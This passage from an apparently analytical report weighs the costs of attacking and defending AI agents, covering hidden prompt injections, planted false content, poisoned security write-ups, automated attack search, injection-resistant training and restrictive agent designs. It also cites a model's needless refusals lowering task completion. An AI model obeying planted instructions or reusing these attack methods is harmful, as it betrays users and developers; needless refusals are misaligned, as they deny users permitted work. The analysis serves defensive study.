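Low success rates probably explain part of this. In the same researchers' trials, compliance peaked at 8%, and the closed commercial models complied in only five of 800 runs, or 0.6%. If the attacker in the worked example used a hidden instruction and 60% of the 10,000 runs received it, 0.6% compliance would produce 36 successes for the $50, and each would have to be worth $1.39 to break even. At 8% compliance, there would be 480 successes, and each would have to be worth about ten cents. Hidden advertising therefore looks unprofitable against the better models, but theft could still be profitable. The trials only tested models on summarising a page, so they are weak evidence about agents that can send money or email.

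These counts are also a poor measure of how often agents encounter false content. Both searches relied on telltale phrases, which an invented restaurant review or a peptide seller's fake testimonial doesn't contain, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. False content was far more effective than instructions in the trading tests, so an attacker who wants money would probably choose it. If so, the searches would miss most of the attacks that are likely to make money.

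### Why cheap attacks can be rare

Internet security had a similar puzzle long before AI agents. In one survey, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates put the share of users who lose control of an account each year below 5%. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain the difference by looking at the attacker's accounts. An attack that works on some people is worth running only if it makes money on average over everyone the attacker tries, including all the failures. In slightly simplified notation, the expected profit from attacking *N* people is

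(1 − *b*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that a given person falls for the attack, and *G* is what the attacker gains if they do. *C* is the cost of attacking all *N* people, and *b* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud anyway.

An attack can lose money overall even when some people are easy and valuable targets. Too few people may fall for it, or the average victim may have too little to take. Several attackers may find the same victims and have to split the proceeds. The bank may catch most of the fraud. Attackers may also pass up a profitable attack because another one makes more.

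Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with a bank account that holds $100 and whose password is the name of the owner's dog. Suppose 1% of people choose such a password, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account per million people. If 100 attackers have the same idea, each can expect $1 for every million people they research.

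### Whether AI makes more attacks pay

An AI agent could do that research much better than the simple program in the example. Suppose it found the dog's name for half of all people and, independently, the username for half, using ten searches per person at Anthropic's price of one cent each. It would break into one account in 400, at a cost of $40 for each $100 account. A lone attacker would make $60 per account. With two rivals doing the same, each attacker could expect only $33 per account and would lose money. A lone attacker would also lose money if more than 60% of the bank transfers failed. Better AI removes the first obstacle, the low success rate, but not competition, fraud detection or the difficulty of collecting the money.

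AI may still be too expensive for personalising mass email. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from attacks that need work on each person. Roitzsch's lecture slides, *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), apply this distinction to the Storm figures. Personalising each email might make spam 4.5 times as effective, but it would pay only if it cost less than $0.00002 per message. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's current price, writing a single sentence costs a little under $0.0001, about five times that limit.

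The change is much larger for attacks that used to take a person an hour. At California's minimum wage, an hour of work costs $16.90, while having the same model read a 1,000-word thread and write a reply costs about a tenth of a cent. Targets with an expected gain between those two amounts were once safe because attacking them would have cost more than the expected gain.

Cheaper attempts also make it easier to choose targets. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to cover costs. Herley shows that the attacker must then find signs 500 times as common among people worth attacking as among everyone else. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, the attacker needs only one success in 200, and signs 50 times as common are enough. Planted content largely avoids this problem, because users identify themselves by asking about the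 topic.

Agents are also more alike than people are. Florêncio and Herley argue that variety protects careless users, because a bad habit is safe when too few people share it to make it worth attacking. Many agents, however, run on the same few models. When Wang and Saxena mixed their 12 strongest false reports into an ordinary news feed, four models from three companies changed their decisions in 46 to 72% of trials. More capable models were not reliably safer. On five attacks that had worked well on the original agent, GPT-5 changed its decision 45% of the time and the older GPT-4o 44%. None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the rates may have fallen. But better reasoning alone cannot expose a false report of an arrest, because nothing else the agent can see contradicts it.

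Every attacker can exploit a weakness that all agents share, though, which limits what each attacker can earn. If ten peptide sellers plant comments in the same thread, an agent may recommend all ten. Each seller then gets roughly a tenth of the customers and earns less, but the users are no better off.

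## What it costs to check what an agent reads

In the worked example, a check cost half a cent, enough for a cheap model to read a page once. Checking whether the page is true costs more. The defender pays for computation, waits for the result and may have to pay a person to review it. The defender also loses any good material that the check rejects by mistake.

### Computation and delay

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write false or misleading articles on 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance. They then gave the articles to a fact-checking agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. Web searches accounted for 11.46 cents of the checking cost, and the model's reading and reasoning accounted for the other 6.40. The ratio ranged from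 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because Grok is cheap to run. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article.

A defender could pay less. The researchers assumed 2.5 cents per search, which implies four to five searches per article. Anthropic charges one cent per search, and Gemini 3.8 Flash currently costs a quarter as much per token as Sonnet 4.6. With both savings, a check would cost about six cents, if the cheaper model could do the job with the same amount of text. That is still 12 times the half cent in the worked example. Checking 40 pages would cost about $2.50, while the user's expected loss is only 30 cents per run.

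Comparing the cost of checking an article with the cost of writing it is a little misleading, though, because writing is the smallest part of an attacker's expenses. The Chinese vendor in the Fudan experiment charged $1.08 to place one post, six times the price of a full check. The defender's main difficulty is not knowing which page to check. If one page in 1,000 is corrupt, checking every page at 17.86 cents costs $179 for each corrupt page.

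Checks also take time. A 2025 fact-checking competition required entrants to use openly available models and verify each claim in under a minute, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025). The leaderboard in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) lists systems that took between 7 and 54 seconds per claim. The slowest system won, giving a correct verdict and adequate evidence for 33% of claims. The fastest did so for 20%, no worse than the organisers' baseline, which took 34 seconds per claim. An agent can check many claims at once, so 40 pages need not take 40 times as long, and most people would wait a minute for a research report. But if a trading agent spends 54 seconds verifying a report of a chief executive's arrest, and the report is true, faster traders will already have sold.

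### False alarms

A defender can run a quick filter on every page and check in full only the pages it flags. Suppose one page in 1,000 is corrupt, and the filter catches 95% of corrupt pages and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Among 100,000 pages, 100 are corrupt, and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean pages, so only 95 of the 2,093 flagged pages, or 4.5%, are corrupt.

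In general, if a share *p* of pages is corrupt, and the filter flags a share *t* of corrupt pages and a share *f* of clean ones, then

share of flagged pages that are corrupt = *p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Catching more corrupt pages hardly changes the share of flagged pages that are corrupt. Even a filter that caught every corrupt page would raise it to only 4.8%. For half of the flagged pages to be corrupt, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%. The share also depends heavily on how common corrupt pages are.

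| Corrupt pages | Share of flagged pages that are corrupt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 8 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% |

The last row uses the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found pages with hidden instructions. The same filter is therefore far more useful on a topic that attackers target heavily, such as peptides, than on the web as a whole.

The effect of false alarms depends on what happens to the flagged pages. If the agent discarded them, a run of 40 pages would lose less than one good page on average, although 55% of runs would lose at least one. This does little harm if the remaining pages contain the same information, but more if the lost page was the only account by someone who had used the product.

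Having a person review each flagged page costs much more. Five minutes at California's minimum wage costs $1.41, and the reviewer checks 22 flagged pages for each corrupt one, which comes to $31. Sending those 22 pages to the fact-checking agent instead would cost about $3.90. Running the filter, at 0.26 cents per page, adds $2.70 for each corrupt page it catches. The total with the agent is about $6.70, far less than $179, but this assumes the filter catches 95% of planted text with few false alarms.

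### Three defences for deep-research agents

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech looked for such a filter, and also tried defences that act before and after filtering. The simplest was to block eight platforms where the public can post, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This stops every attack through those platforms, but not attacks through smaller forums or hacked websites. Co-STORM didn't search for replacement pages when the researchers blocked the platforms, so the number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 and its reports became 6% shorter.

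Blocking barely lowered the reports' grades. A language model scored them from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The researchers still describe blocking as harmful to quality, and they warn that such grades mostly reflect how well the agent's underlying model writes. The warning is fair, since a report on cancelling an internet subscription can read just as well without the experiences of people who have tried it. But the case against blocking remains largely unproven, and OpenAI's agent already cites almost no user-generated pages.

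The next defence was to screen each search result before the agent used it. Asking a language model to judge every result would increase the number of model calls by 33 to 61%, depending on the agent. Judging only user-generated results would increase it by 7 to 11%. The researchers calculated these increases but did not test how many planted sentences a language model would catch.

The researchers tested cheaper statistical filters instead. Earlier attacks on AI systems' databases often used garbled strings of words, which a filter can spot because a language model rates them as improbable. The researchers compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 clean ones of the same length. They scored each filter by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. The three filters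 scored 0.615, 0.650 and 0.675, but only when fluent text was treated as suspicious. The planted sentences were more fluent than what people write on forums, so an ordinary filter for odd text would tend to remove genuine posts and keep the planted advertising.

Even the best of these scores falls far short of what the base-rate example requires. If the filter's scores follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads in the study, a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of clean snippets would catch less than 2% of planted ones.

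Finally, the researchers looked for signs of manipulation by comparing each finished corrupted report with the one the same agent wrote on the same question without the planted text. The average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Clean reports on different questions within a topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80. This is not a very demanding test, because reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. But it does show that one added recommendation changes a report too little for a comparison of whole reports to reveal it.

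A more promising check, which the study did not include, would be to look up each business the finished report recommends. Searching for five names would cost five cents at Anthropic's price, so in the worked example the check would save money if it caught more than one attack in six. It would probably catch Sol Azteca, a restaurant that existed only in one sentence. An attacker could respond by creating a website and a few reviews for the restaurant, and the agent would then need evidence written by someone other than the attacker.

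### Claims an agent cannot test

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied what happens when an agent lacks such evidence. They worked with AI security agents, which look for ways to break into software and consult write-ups that researchers have published. The team wrote false write-ups and counted an attack as successful if the agent's plan came to depend on a claim found only in the false write-up.

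The targets were 11 practice hacking puzzles and 11 real software vulnerabilities. In some tests the researchers gave the false write-up directly to the agent. In others they hid it in a private copy of a collection of 8,651 write-ups, which the agent had to search. Where necessary, they removed accurate write-ups that competed with the false one. They tested two generations of Claude and also ran some of the puzzles on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

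Park and colleagues argue that the results depended on what the agent could use to refute a claim. They use the term "verification boundary" for the line between claims the agent can challenge and claims it can't.

| Kind of claim | What could refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | The code or settings in front of the agent | Agents rejected it |
| Knowledge-verifiable | What the model learned in training | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones accepted |
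| Runtime-dependent | Only the behaviour of outside software when it runs | Agents accepted it |

Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claim every time for three famous vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell. The other eight vulnerabilities became public after its training data ended, and it accepted the false claims about seven of them, in products such as SharePoint and OpenSSL. It rejected the eighth claim, about the Redis database, because it knew enough about how Redis works. An earlier model had accepted that claim.

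The researchers chose claims about runtime behaviour for the recent vulnerabilities, and they assigned the levels partly by looking at which claims the agent had accepted, so the split between 0% and 100% is not independent evidence for the classification. The results do show that a single false document can be enough to convince an agent that has nothing to check it against.

The boundary also depends on how much checking the agent does. None of the agents checked the exact version of the running software or tested its behavior. An agent with a test machine could settle many runtime claims, but somebody would have to pay for the machine and wait for the test. Writing the false claim took the researchers 30 to 60 minutes, worth $8 to $17 at California's minimum wage, although a person with the necessary skills would charge more.

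A cheaper remedy was to instruct the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not. The agent then almost never accepted the false claim in five puzzles where it had always done so before. The instruction worked because the agent could rely on the source code instead. An agent with no other evidence still cannot determine whether the claim is true, so it can only be cautious. Retrieving several sources also helped, but only when at least one of them was right.

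Some consumer questions are also easier to check than others. An agent can look up a vacuum cleaner's weight on the manufacturer's page, and its training covers the well-known antivirus brands. But finding out whether a new antivirus program slows down a laptop requires running it, and the only people who claim to have done so may work for the seller.

### When checkers run out of time

Checking can also fail because too much arrives at once. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, describes this problem in scientific publishing. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept down the number that reviewers had to read. Ma argues that filtering lasts only while the cost of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the reviewers' total capacity. If *V* items arrive each week,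 each takes *h* hours to check, and the reviewers have *H* hours between them, the condition is

*h* × *V* ≤ *H*

If AI triples the number of papers, reviewers must check each one in a third of the time, find three times as many hours, or let some through unchecked.

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, investigate every report of a security flaw, and from 2019 they paid rewards for genuine ones. In July 2025 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about two reports were arriving each week. About 20% were AI-written junk, and only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. By September the rate had risen to three or four reports a week. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report took from hours to several days and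 usually involved several of the team's seven members.

According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first made reporters state on the submission form whether they had used AI, but after the first few reports hardly anyone admitted it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also shamed them publicly, which helped but not enough. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

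The junk then almost disappeared, but the overload got worse. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16% were real vulnerabilities. Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement, although the rewards ended at nearly the same time, which may have contributed. In October, about ten reports arrived per day for several days (Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026).

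At that rate, a week brings 70 reports. If each took four hours of work, they would take 280 hours, the full working week of seven people. The true average was probably lower, because Stenberg spent most of that week working through the reports himself. Even so, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) he described all the key maintainers as overloaded. Accurate reports take more of their time than junk, because a maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist but has to investigate a plausible one.

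Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), quote a starker example from the security vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. The vendor assumes each finding takes half an hour to review, so reviewing them all would cost $128,000. That is $36 per finding, about 400 times the nine cents each one cost to generate.

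In response, the curl project has since 26 October asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. The pressure has eased somewhat. In the week to 21 November the team received eight reports, none of them a real vulnerability, and by then more than 200 people, a record, had contributed code during the year (*Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026). But when another 25 AI findings arrived in early December, the team put them all off until after its next release (*Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026).

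The capacity condition applies less directly to an agent that reads the web, because the agent decides how many pages to open. Moderators, search engines and shared checking services have to deal with everything people post.

### Where AI makes checking cheaper

AI also helps the people who check. Many of the curl reports now come with a small program that triggers the reported problem, so a maintainer can run it instead of taking the reporter's word. Producing such a program used to be a difficult part of the reporter's work, but Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that it now takes a prompt or two.

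AI is worse at judging whether a problem matters than at finding one. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl project 45 reports of vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), 41 pointed to real problems in the code, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

Checking whether a document supports a claim has also become very cheap. Several companies now sell decision models, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. *PremiseCheck* (2026) lists one at $0.042 per million tokens, or about a hundredth of a cent for a 2,500-token page. Its system, which combines a decision model with a larger language model, matched GPT-5.5 at checking peer-review comments, at about half the cost.

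Accuracy has not improved as much as price. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a checker their company sells on 29,320 claims, each with a source document. It accepted 82% of the supported claims and caught 77% of the unsupported ones, for an average of 79.5%, level with the best published system. If one claim in 1,000 were unsupported, a checker with those rates would raise more than 230 false alarms for each unsupported claim it caught.

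The cheap models did best at clearing claims. When two of them confidently agreed that a document supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time. But they settled only a fifth of the claims this way, and the system passed the rest to a more expensive model. So a cheap first stage saves less in practice than in the $6.70 calculation, where it cleared 98% of pages.

This kind of checking catches an agent that misreports its sources, but it would not catch the Sol Azteca recommendation, because the altered Reddit snippet did recommend the restaurant. To catch that, the checker needs evidence from other sources. *ClaimCheck* (2025) puts the cost of checking a claim against the web at about one cent with its own system and three cents with GPT-4o, so money is no longer the main obstacle to checking a single important claim.

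Finding good evidence is harder. DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged. Web search improved the results only moderately, even though the answers were online. Supplying PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled the average score. The best models of late 2026 probably search better than these did, but the result suggests that automated checking works best where somebody reliable has already investigated the claim. That is much more likely for a false claim about a well-known politician than for one about a new peptide.

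Careful attackers can also hide a falsehood among true statements. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang and colleagues' fact-checking agent found support for 83% of the claims in one set of rewritten news articles, compared with about 96% in the originals. A checker that samples a few sentences from such an article will often find nothing wrong.

The gap between the cost of writing a claim and the cost of checking it is therefore closing for claims that come with a test the checker can run or that a trusted document already settles. It is closing much more slowly for new claims about obscure products. Cheaper models can search faster for evidence about a new supplement, but they can't find independent tests that nobody has run.

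## What it costs to make agents resist hidden instructions

An agent can resist hidden instructions just by not following them, while resisting false content requires a defender to find out what is true. Agent makers therefore train models to ignore instructions in web pages and emails, or restrict what an agent can do after it has read such text. Both approaches cost money and can make the agent less useful.

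### Why the success rate is not enough

Researchers usually grade these defences by attack success rate, which depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained with Meta-SecAlign, until then the best published defence of its kind. Standard, fixed attack texts succeeded in 2.2% of cases. An automated attacker that could revise its text up to 800 times succeeded in 78.8% of a subset of those cases.

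The attack success rate also counts an attack that works on the first try the same as one that uses up the attacker's whole budget, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out. Cost per success reflects that difference if it includes the money spent on failed attacks, as it does in *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks on chatbots' safety rules.

### The SecPO experiment

SecPO trains a model to ignore planted instructions. The model is shown a document containing such an instruction and two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted text. Training rewards it for preferring the first. To preserve the model's general abilities, training also penalises it for straying from its original behaviour. Meta-SecAlign defines that behaviour as the original model's response to the corrupted document, which pulls the new model back towards obeying the planted text. SecPO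 uses the response to the clean document instead. It also trains on stronger attacks, each the best of up to 240 tries.

The researchers applied SecPO to Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download, and tested it in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle email, Slack messages and travel bookings. The test covered 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The attacker knew the user's task and had up to 800 tries at each combination.

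| Model | Successes out of 80 | Mean spending on successful attacks | Cost per success with failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 65 (81.3%) | $0.88 | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 63 (78.8%) | $5.92 | $18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 7 (8.8%) | $34.90 | $1,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 (11.3%) | $8.64 | $340 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 (90.0%) | $2.68 | $6 |

The last column is a recalculation. It assumes that every failed search used all 800 tries, at the same price per try as the successful searches. Against SecPO, successful searches averaged 227 tries and $34.90, or about 15 cents per try, so a failed one would cost $123. With seven successes and 73 failures, the cost per success is

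(7 × $34.90 + 73 × $123) / 7 ≈ $1,300

On successful attacks alone, SecPO looks six times as expensive to beat as Meta-SecAlign. With failures included, it is about 75 times as expensive.

The figure of 800 tries per failed search is an upper limit. Chen and colleagues write that a search may use fewer, and their software discards any text it has already tested. If failed searches averaged 400 tries, the cost per success against SecPO would be about $680. The price per try is also uncertain, since it was only five cents against Meta-SecAlign, which has the same underlying model. Pricing the failed searches at that rate would lower the SecPO figure to about $490. Because there were only seven successes, the study's 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from 3.6% to 17.2%, which corresponds to a cost per success of between $3,300 and $630.

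Using a cheaper model to write the attacks would change the result more. The $1,300 reflects the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote them with its reasoning set to the maximum. The researchers have released a version that uses cheaper models and can run all 80 searches to the full 800 tries for under $200. If it also succeeded seven times, each success would cost less than $30, and even if it succeeded only once, that success would cost less than $200. The ratios between models are therefore probably more stable than the dollar amounts. However, real attackers rarely know exactly what the user has asked for, so their successes should cost more than those in the test.

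### Spreading the cost of finding attacks

Attackers can also reuse what they learned from earlier targets. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which keeps a record of the attacks that worked and uses it against other models. Setting it up cost about $147, mostly for the model that wrote the attacks. With a Claude Code subscription, the additional cost was about $20. The usual alternative is to train an attacking model by trial and error, which can take 10,000 queries to the target. Those queries cost more than $100 if the target is GPT-5.

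These sums are small when spread across many targets, but the attacks transfer unevenly to other models. Given ten tries per case, PIMiner succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in its training, in 76% of cases in one test set and 87% in another. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in one of 21 cases and one of 30.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra. Within ten tries, the attacker succeeded in 45% of cases against that model and in 47% against GPT-6 Luna, which it had never encountered. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate that training such an attacker takes at least 78 GPU-hours, or about $160 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. When they ran the same attacker against Claude Haiku 5.5, it succeeded in only five of 97 cases, with 100 tries at each.

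Their own system, AutoPI, needs no training. In its broadest configuration, it used 96 GPU-hours and succeeded in about 400 of 946 cases against Qwen3.6-35B, or roughly 50 cents per success at the same assumed rate. Each success took about 750 runs of the target agent. Against Haiku 5.5, AutoPI succeeded in six of 97 cases, with about 7,400 runs per success. A stock text had already worked on the first try in four of those six, so hundreds of further tries per case added only two successes.

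Set-up costs are therefore a minor obstacle, and the attacker's total cost depends mostly on which model the victim uses. Model makers can raise that cost a little by making their models refuse to write such attacks. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse, but several Chinese models, including versions of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, still write them.

### What training costs the defender

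Training Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO took seven hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or about $220 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. The researchers kept the cost low by reusing attacks they had generated while training a smaller model. That earlier run took 18 hours on 16 chips, or about $1,150 at the same rate, plus fees for about 4.6 million attack attempts. They have published the training data, so other developers can avoid that expense.

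In the worked example, the attacker paid once and defenders paid on every run. Training partly reverses this, because the developer pays $220 once and anyone who wants a new attack on the model must pay the higher price. The advantage lasts only until attackers find a method the training did not cover.

The companies with the most widely used models spend far more. OpenAI trained an automated attacker and used it to harden GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and that it was the largest documented safety training run for a language model. The paper still describes robustness as "far from solved". Two months later, Yin and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded within ten tries in 94% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% against Terra.

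Training need not make a model less useful. The SecPO model averaged 89.1% on six tests of general ability, against 88.9% for the original, and did about as well on ordinary agent tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 may have lost some usefulness. In AgentDyn, a test in which agents must adjust their plans to what they read, it completed 42 of 60 tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 50 and the undefended Qwen model 43. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to needless refusals. But in a separate test with 1,838 attacks, only 2.2% succeeded against Opus 5.0, compared with 20.8% against GPT-5.5.

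### What restrictions cost the defender

A developer can also put limits around the model, so that the agent can do little harm even if it obeys a hidden instruction. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), such systems separate privileges, track where information came from, run the agent in a sealed environment or check each action against a policy. CaMeL, one of the best-known designs, plans the task from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, so the text cannot add steps to the plan.

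*CapLite* (2026) compared five such systems, including its own, on 15 small models. Without any defence, the agent used 28,000 tokens per task.

| System | Tokens per task | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 93,700 | 27% | 20 |
| Progent | 63,400 | 41% | 676 |
| IPIGuard | 60,500 | 36% | 435 |
| DRIFT | 28,100 | 35% | 214 |
| CapLite | 17,100 | 29% | 0 |

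The two safest systems completed the fewest tasks. CaMeL's extra tokens would cost about five cents per task at the input price of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Delay may matter more, since *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL and IPIGuard took ten to a hundred times as long as an agent without defences.

A defense can cost more in unfinished work than in tokens. Damianakis and Psounis took 351 attacks that had worked on an undefended agent and repeated them against each of three restrictive systems. Only 3 to 8% worked again, although the attacker did not try to adapt. The systems also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed by 18 to 32 percentage points. If a completed task is worth $1 to the user, the average loss is 18 to 32 cents per task attempted.

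How much usefulness agents lose to these defences depends on the kind of work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's effect on usefulness in AgentDojo as comparatively modest. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test with coding agents, Progent's limits cut usefulness by 64 to 75% on three of four models. A control modelled on CaMeL reduced usefulness less but hardly reduced successful attacks. Both defences in *INFUSE* were adapted for agents that type free-form commands, so the original designs might do better.

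Restrictions work poorly when the agent has to decide what to do based on what it reads. In one AgentDyn task, the agent must look up the rating of newly bought shoes and buy a different pair if the rating is below 4.0. A ban on purchases after reading outside text would make the task impossible. If the agent is allowed to buy, a false rating can trigger the purchase without any hidden instruction.

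For most web research, even five cents per task is a lot to pay for protection. If eight pages in a million contain a hidden instruction, an agent that reads 40 pages per task and follows 8% of the hidden instructions it meets would follow one about once every 39,000 tasks. Protection would then be worth the price only if each incident cost more than about $1,900. Restrictions make more sense for agents that can spend money or open private files.

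### When a $1,300 attack still pays

The $1,300 is mainly the cost of finding a text that works, and an attacker who can reuse the text pays it only once. Suppose placing the text costs another $50, 6,000 agent runs receive it, and it works in 5% of them. The attacker gets 300 successes at $4.50 each. Hidden advertising worth ten cents per success would bring in $30, while stealing $20 from each victim would bring in $6,000.

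The 5% is a guess, because the SecPO test counted a text as successful if it worked once on one task. A text that works across many tasks may cost more to find. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a more relevant measure, although it covers attacks on chatbots' safety rules. It estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a text that works on a set share of requests.

Attacking a single victim can also be profitable. If a bank stops 80% of fraudulent transfers, an attacker who takes over a $10,000 account can expect to keep $2,000, or $700 after the $1,300 cost of finding the attack. A successful attack on the undefended model costs $7, so any account holding more than $35 would be worth attacking. SecPO raises that threshold to $6,500, so it protects most people with small balances much better than it protects a company's payment agent.

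Compromising some victims also gives the attacker access to many others. Chen and colleagues cite a February 2026 incident in which a coding agent read the title of a GitHub issue, a public report about a piece of software, and ran the attacker's code. This led to an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline, which could reach anyone who installed that version.

Agent makers can limit reuse by quickly spotting and blocking the text. If the maker in the first example blocked it after 600 of the 6,000 runs, the attacker would get 30 successes instead of 300, and each would cost $45.

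## Why readers left to themselves check too little

An agent maker that blocks a harmful text protects all its users, while a reader who checks a page for false content does all the work and usually protects nobody else. Two older ideas from economics help explain why such readers check too little and how that affects honest writers.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how buyers who cannot judge quality can drive good products off the market. To take an invented example, suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $4,000, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay at most the average, $7,000. If owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, they withdraw, only the bad cars (the "lemons") remain, and the price falls to $4,000. Akerlof counts this loss of honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty,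 along with what cheats take from buyers (quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*).

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian studied protection that many people share, such as a city wall. If the protection depends on the sum of their efforts, each person stops working when the burden of a little more effort would outweigh the benefit to that person alone. The person with the most to gain relative to the burden does all the work, the others free ride, and the wall ends up weaker than would be best for the city as a whole.

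### How the two ideas apply to agents

Most web pages are free, so writers compete for attention and sales rather than charging readers. If readers can't tell a review based on a week of antivirus tests from one that a model generated for half a cent, the tester earns no more than the faker and may stop testing. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes the same problem among agents that hire other agents from public directories. For example, an agent may advertise that it summarises contract clauses but run on a cheap model that writes fluently and confuses who owes what to whom.

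The worked example can show how large Varian's gap might be. Suppose readers share their results, checking the 40 pages costs 10 cents (roughly the current price with Gemini 3.8 Flash), and each check catches half of the attacks that earlier checks missed. A reader who expects to lose 30 cents saves 15 cents with the first check but only 7.5 cents with the second.

| Readers sharing the results | Checks one reader would pay for | Checks worth buying for the group |
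|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 14 |

Varian proves that, in general, a group of identical people provides the same amount of protection as it grows, even though the best amount rises. Fourteen checks is too many in practice, since similar models tend to miss the same falsehoods. At the original example's price of 20 cents per check, a lone reader wouldn't buy any.

Readers who keep their results to themselves help others only by making attacks less profitable. One reader's check lowers an attacker's expected earnings of $300 by about 1.5 cents. All 10,000 readers would have to check three times each to bring those earnings below the $50 cost of the attack.

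Free riding matters less when protection depends on the least careful person, which Varian calls the weakest-link case. Identical people then provide the right amount of effort, because any effort beyond everyone else's is wasted. An agent that reads many websites is partly a weakest-link case, since an attacker needs to corrupt only one of them. But websites differ widely, and in Varian's model the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection for all. Strict moderation on Reddit therefore does little to protect an agent that also trusts a neglected forum.

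Varian also models an attacker who works against the defender. If the defender has the lower cost relative to its benefit, the attacker gives up. Otherwise the defender has to do as much as possible and still faces attacks. This puts separate readers at a disadvantage, because each reader counts only its own loss while the attacker counts the gains from all 10,000 runs. Readers who pooled their losses would have 10,000 times as much reason to pay for the same check.

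### The information-pollution model

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, combine the two ideas and add a platform. Producers in their model make either high-quality content, which is accurate and useful, or low-quality content, which may be false. Both kinds take AI and skilled human labour. In slightly simplified notation, the output of either kind is

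*Q* = *A* × [*δK*ᵍ + (1 − *δ*)*L*ᵍ]^(1/*g*)

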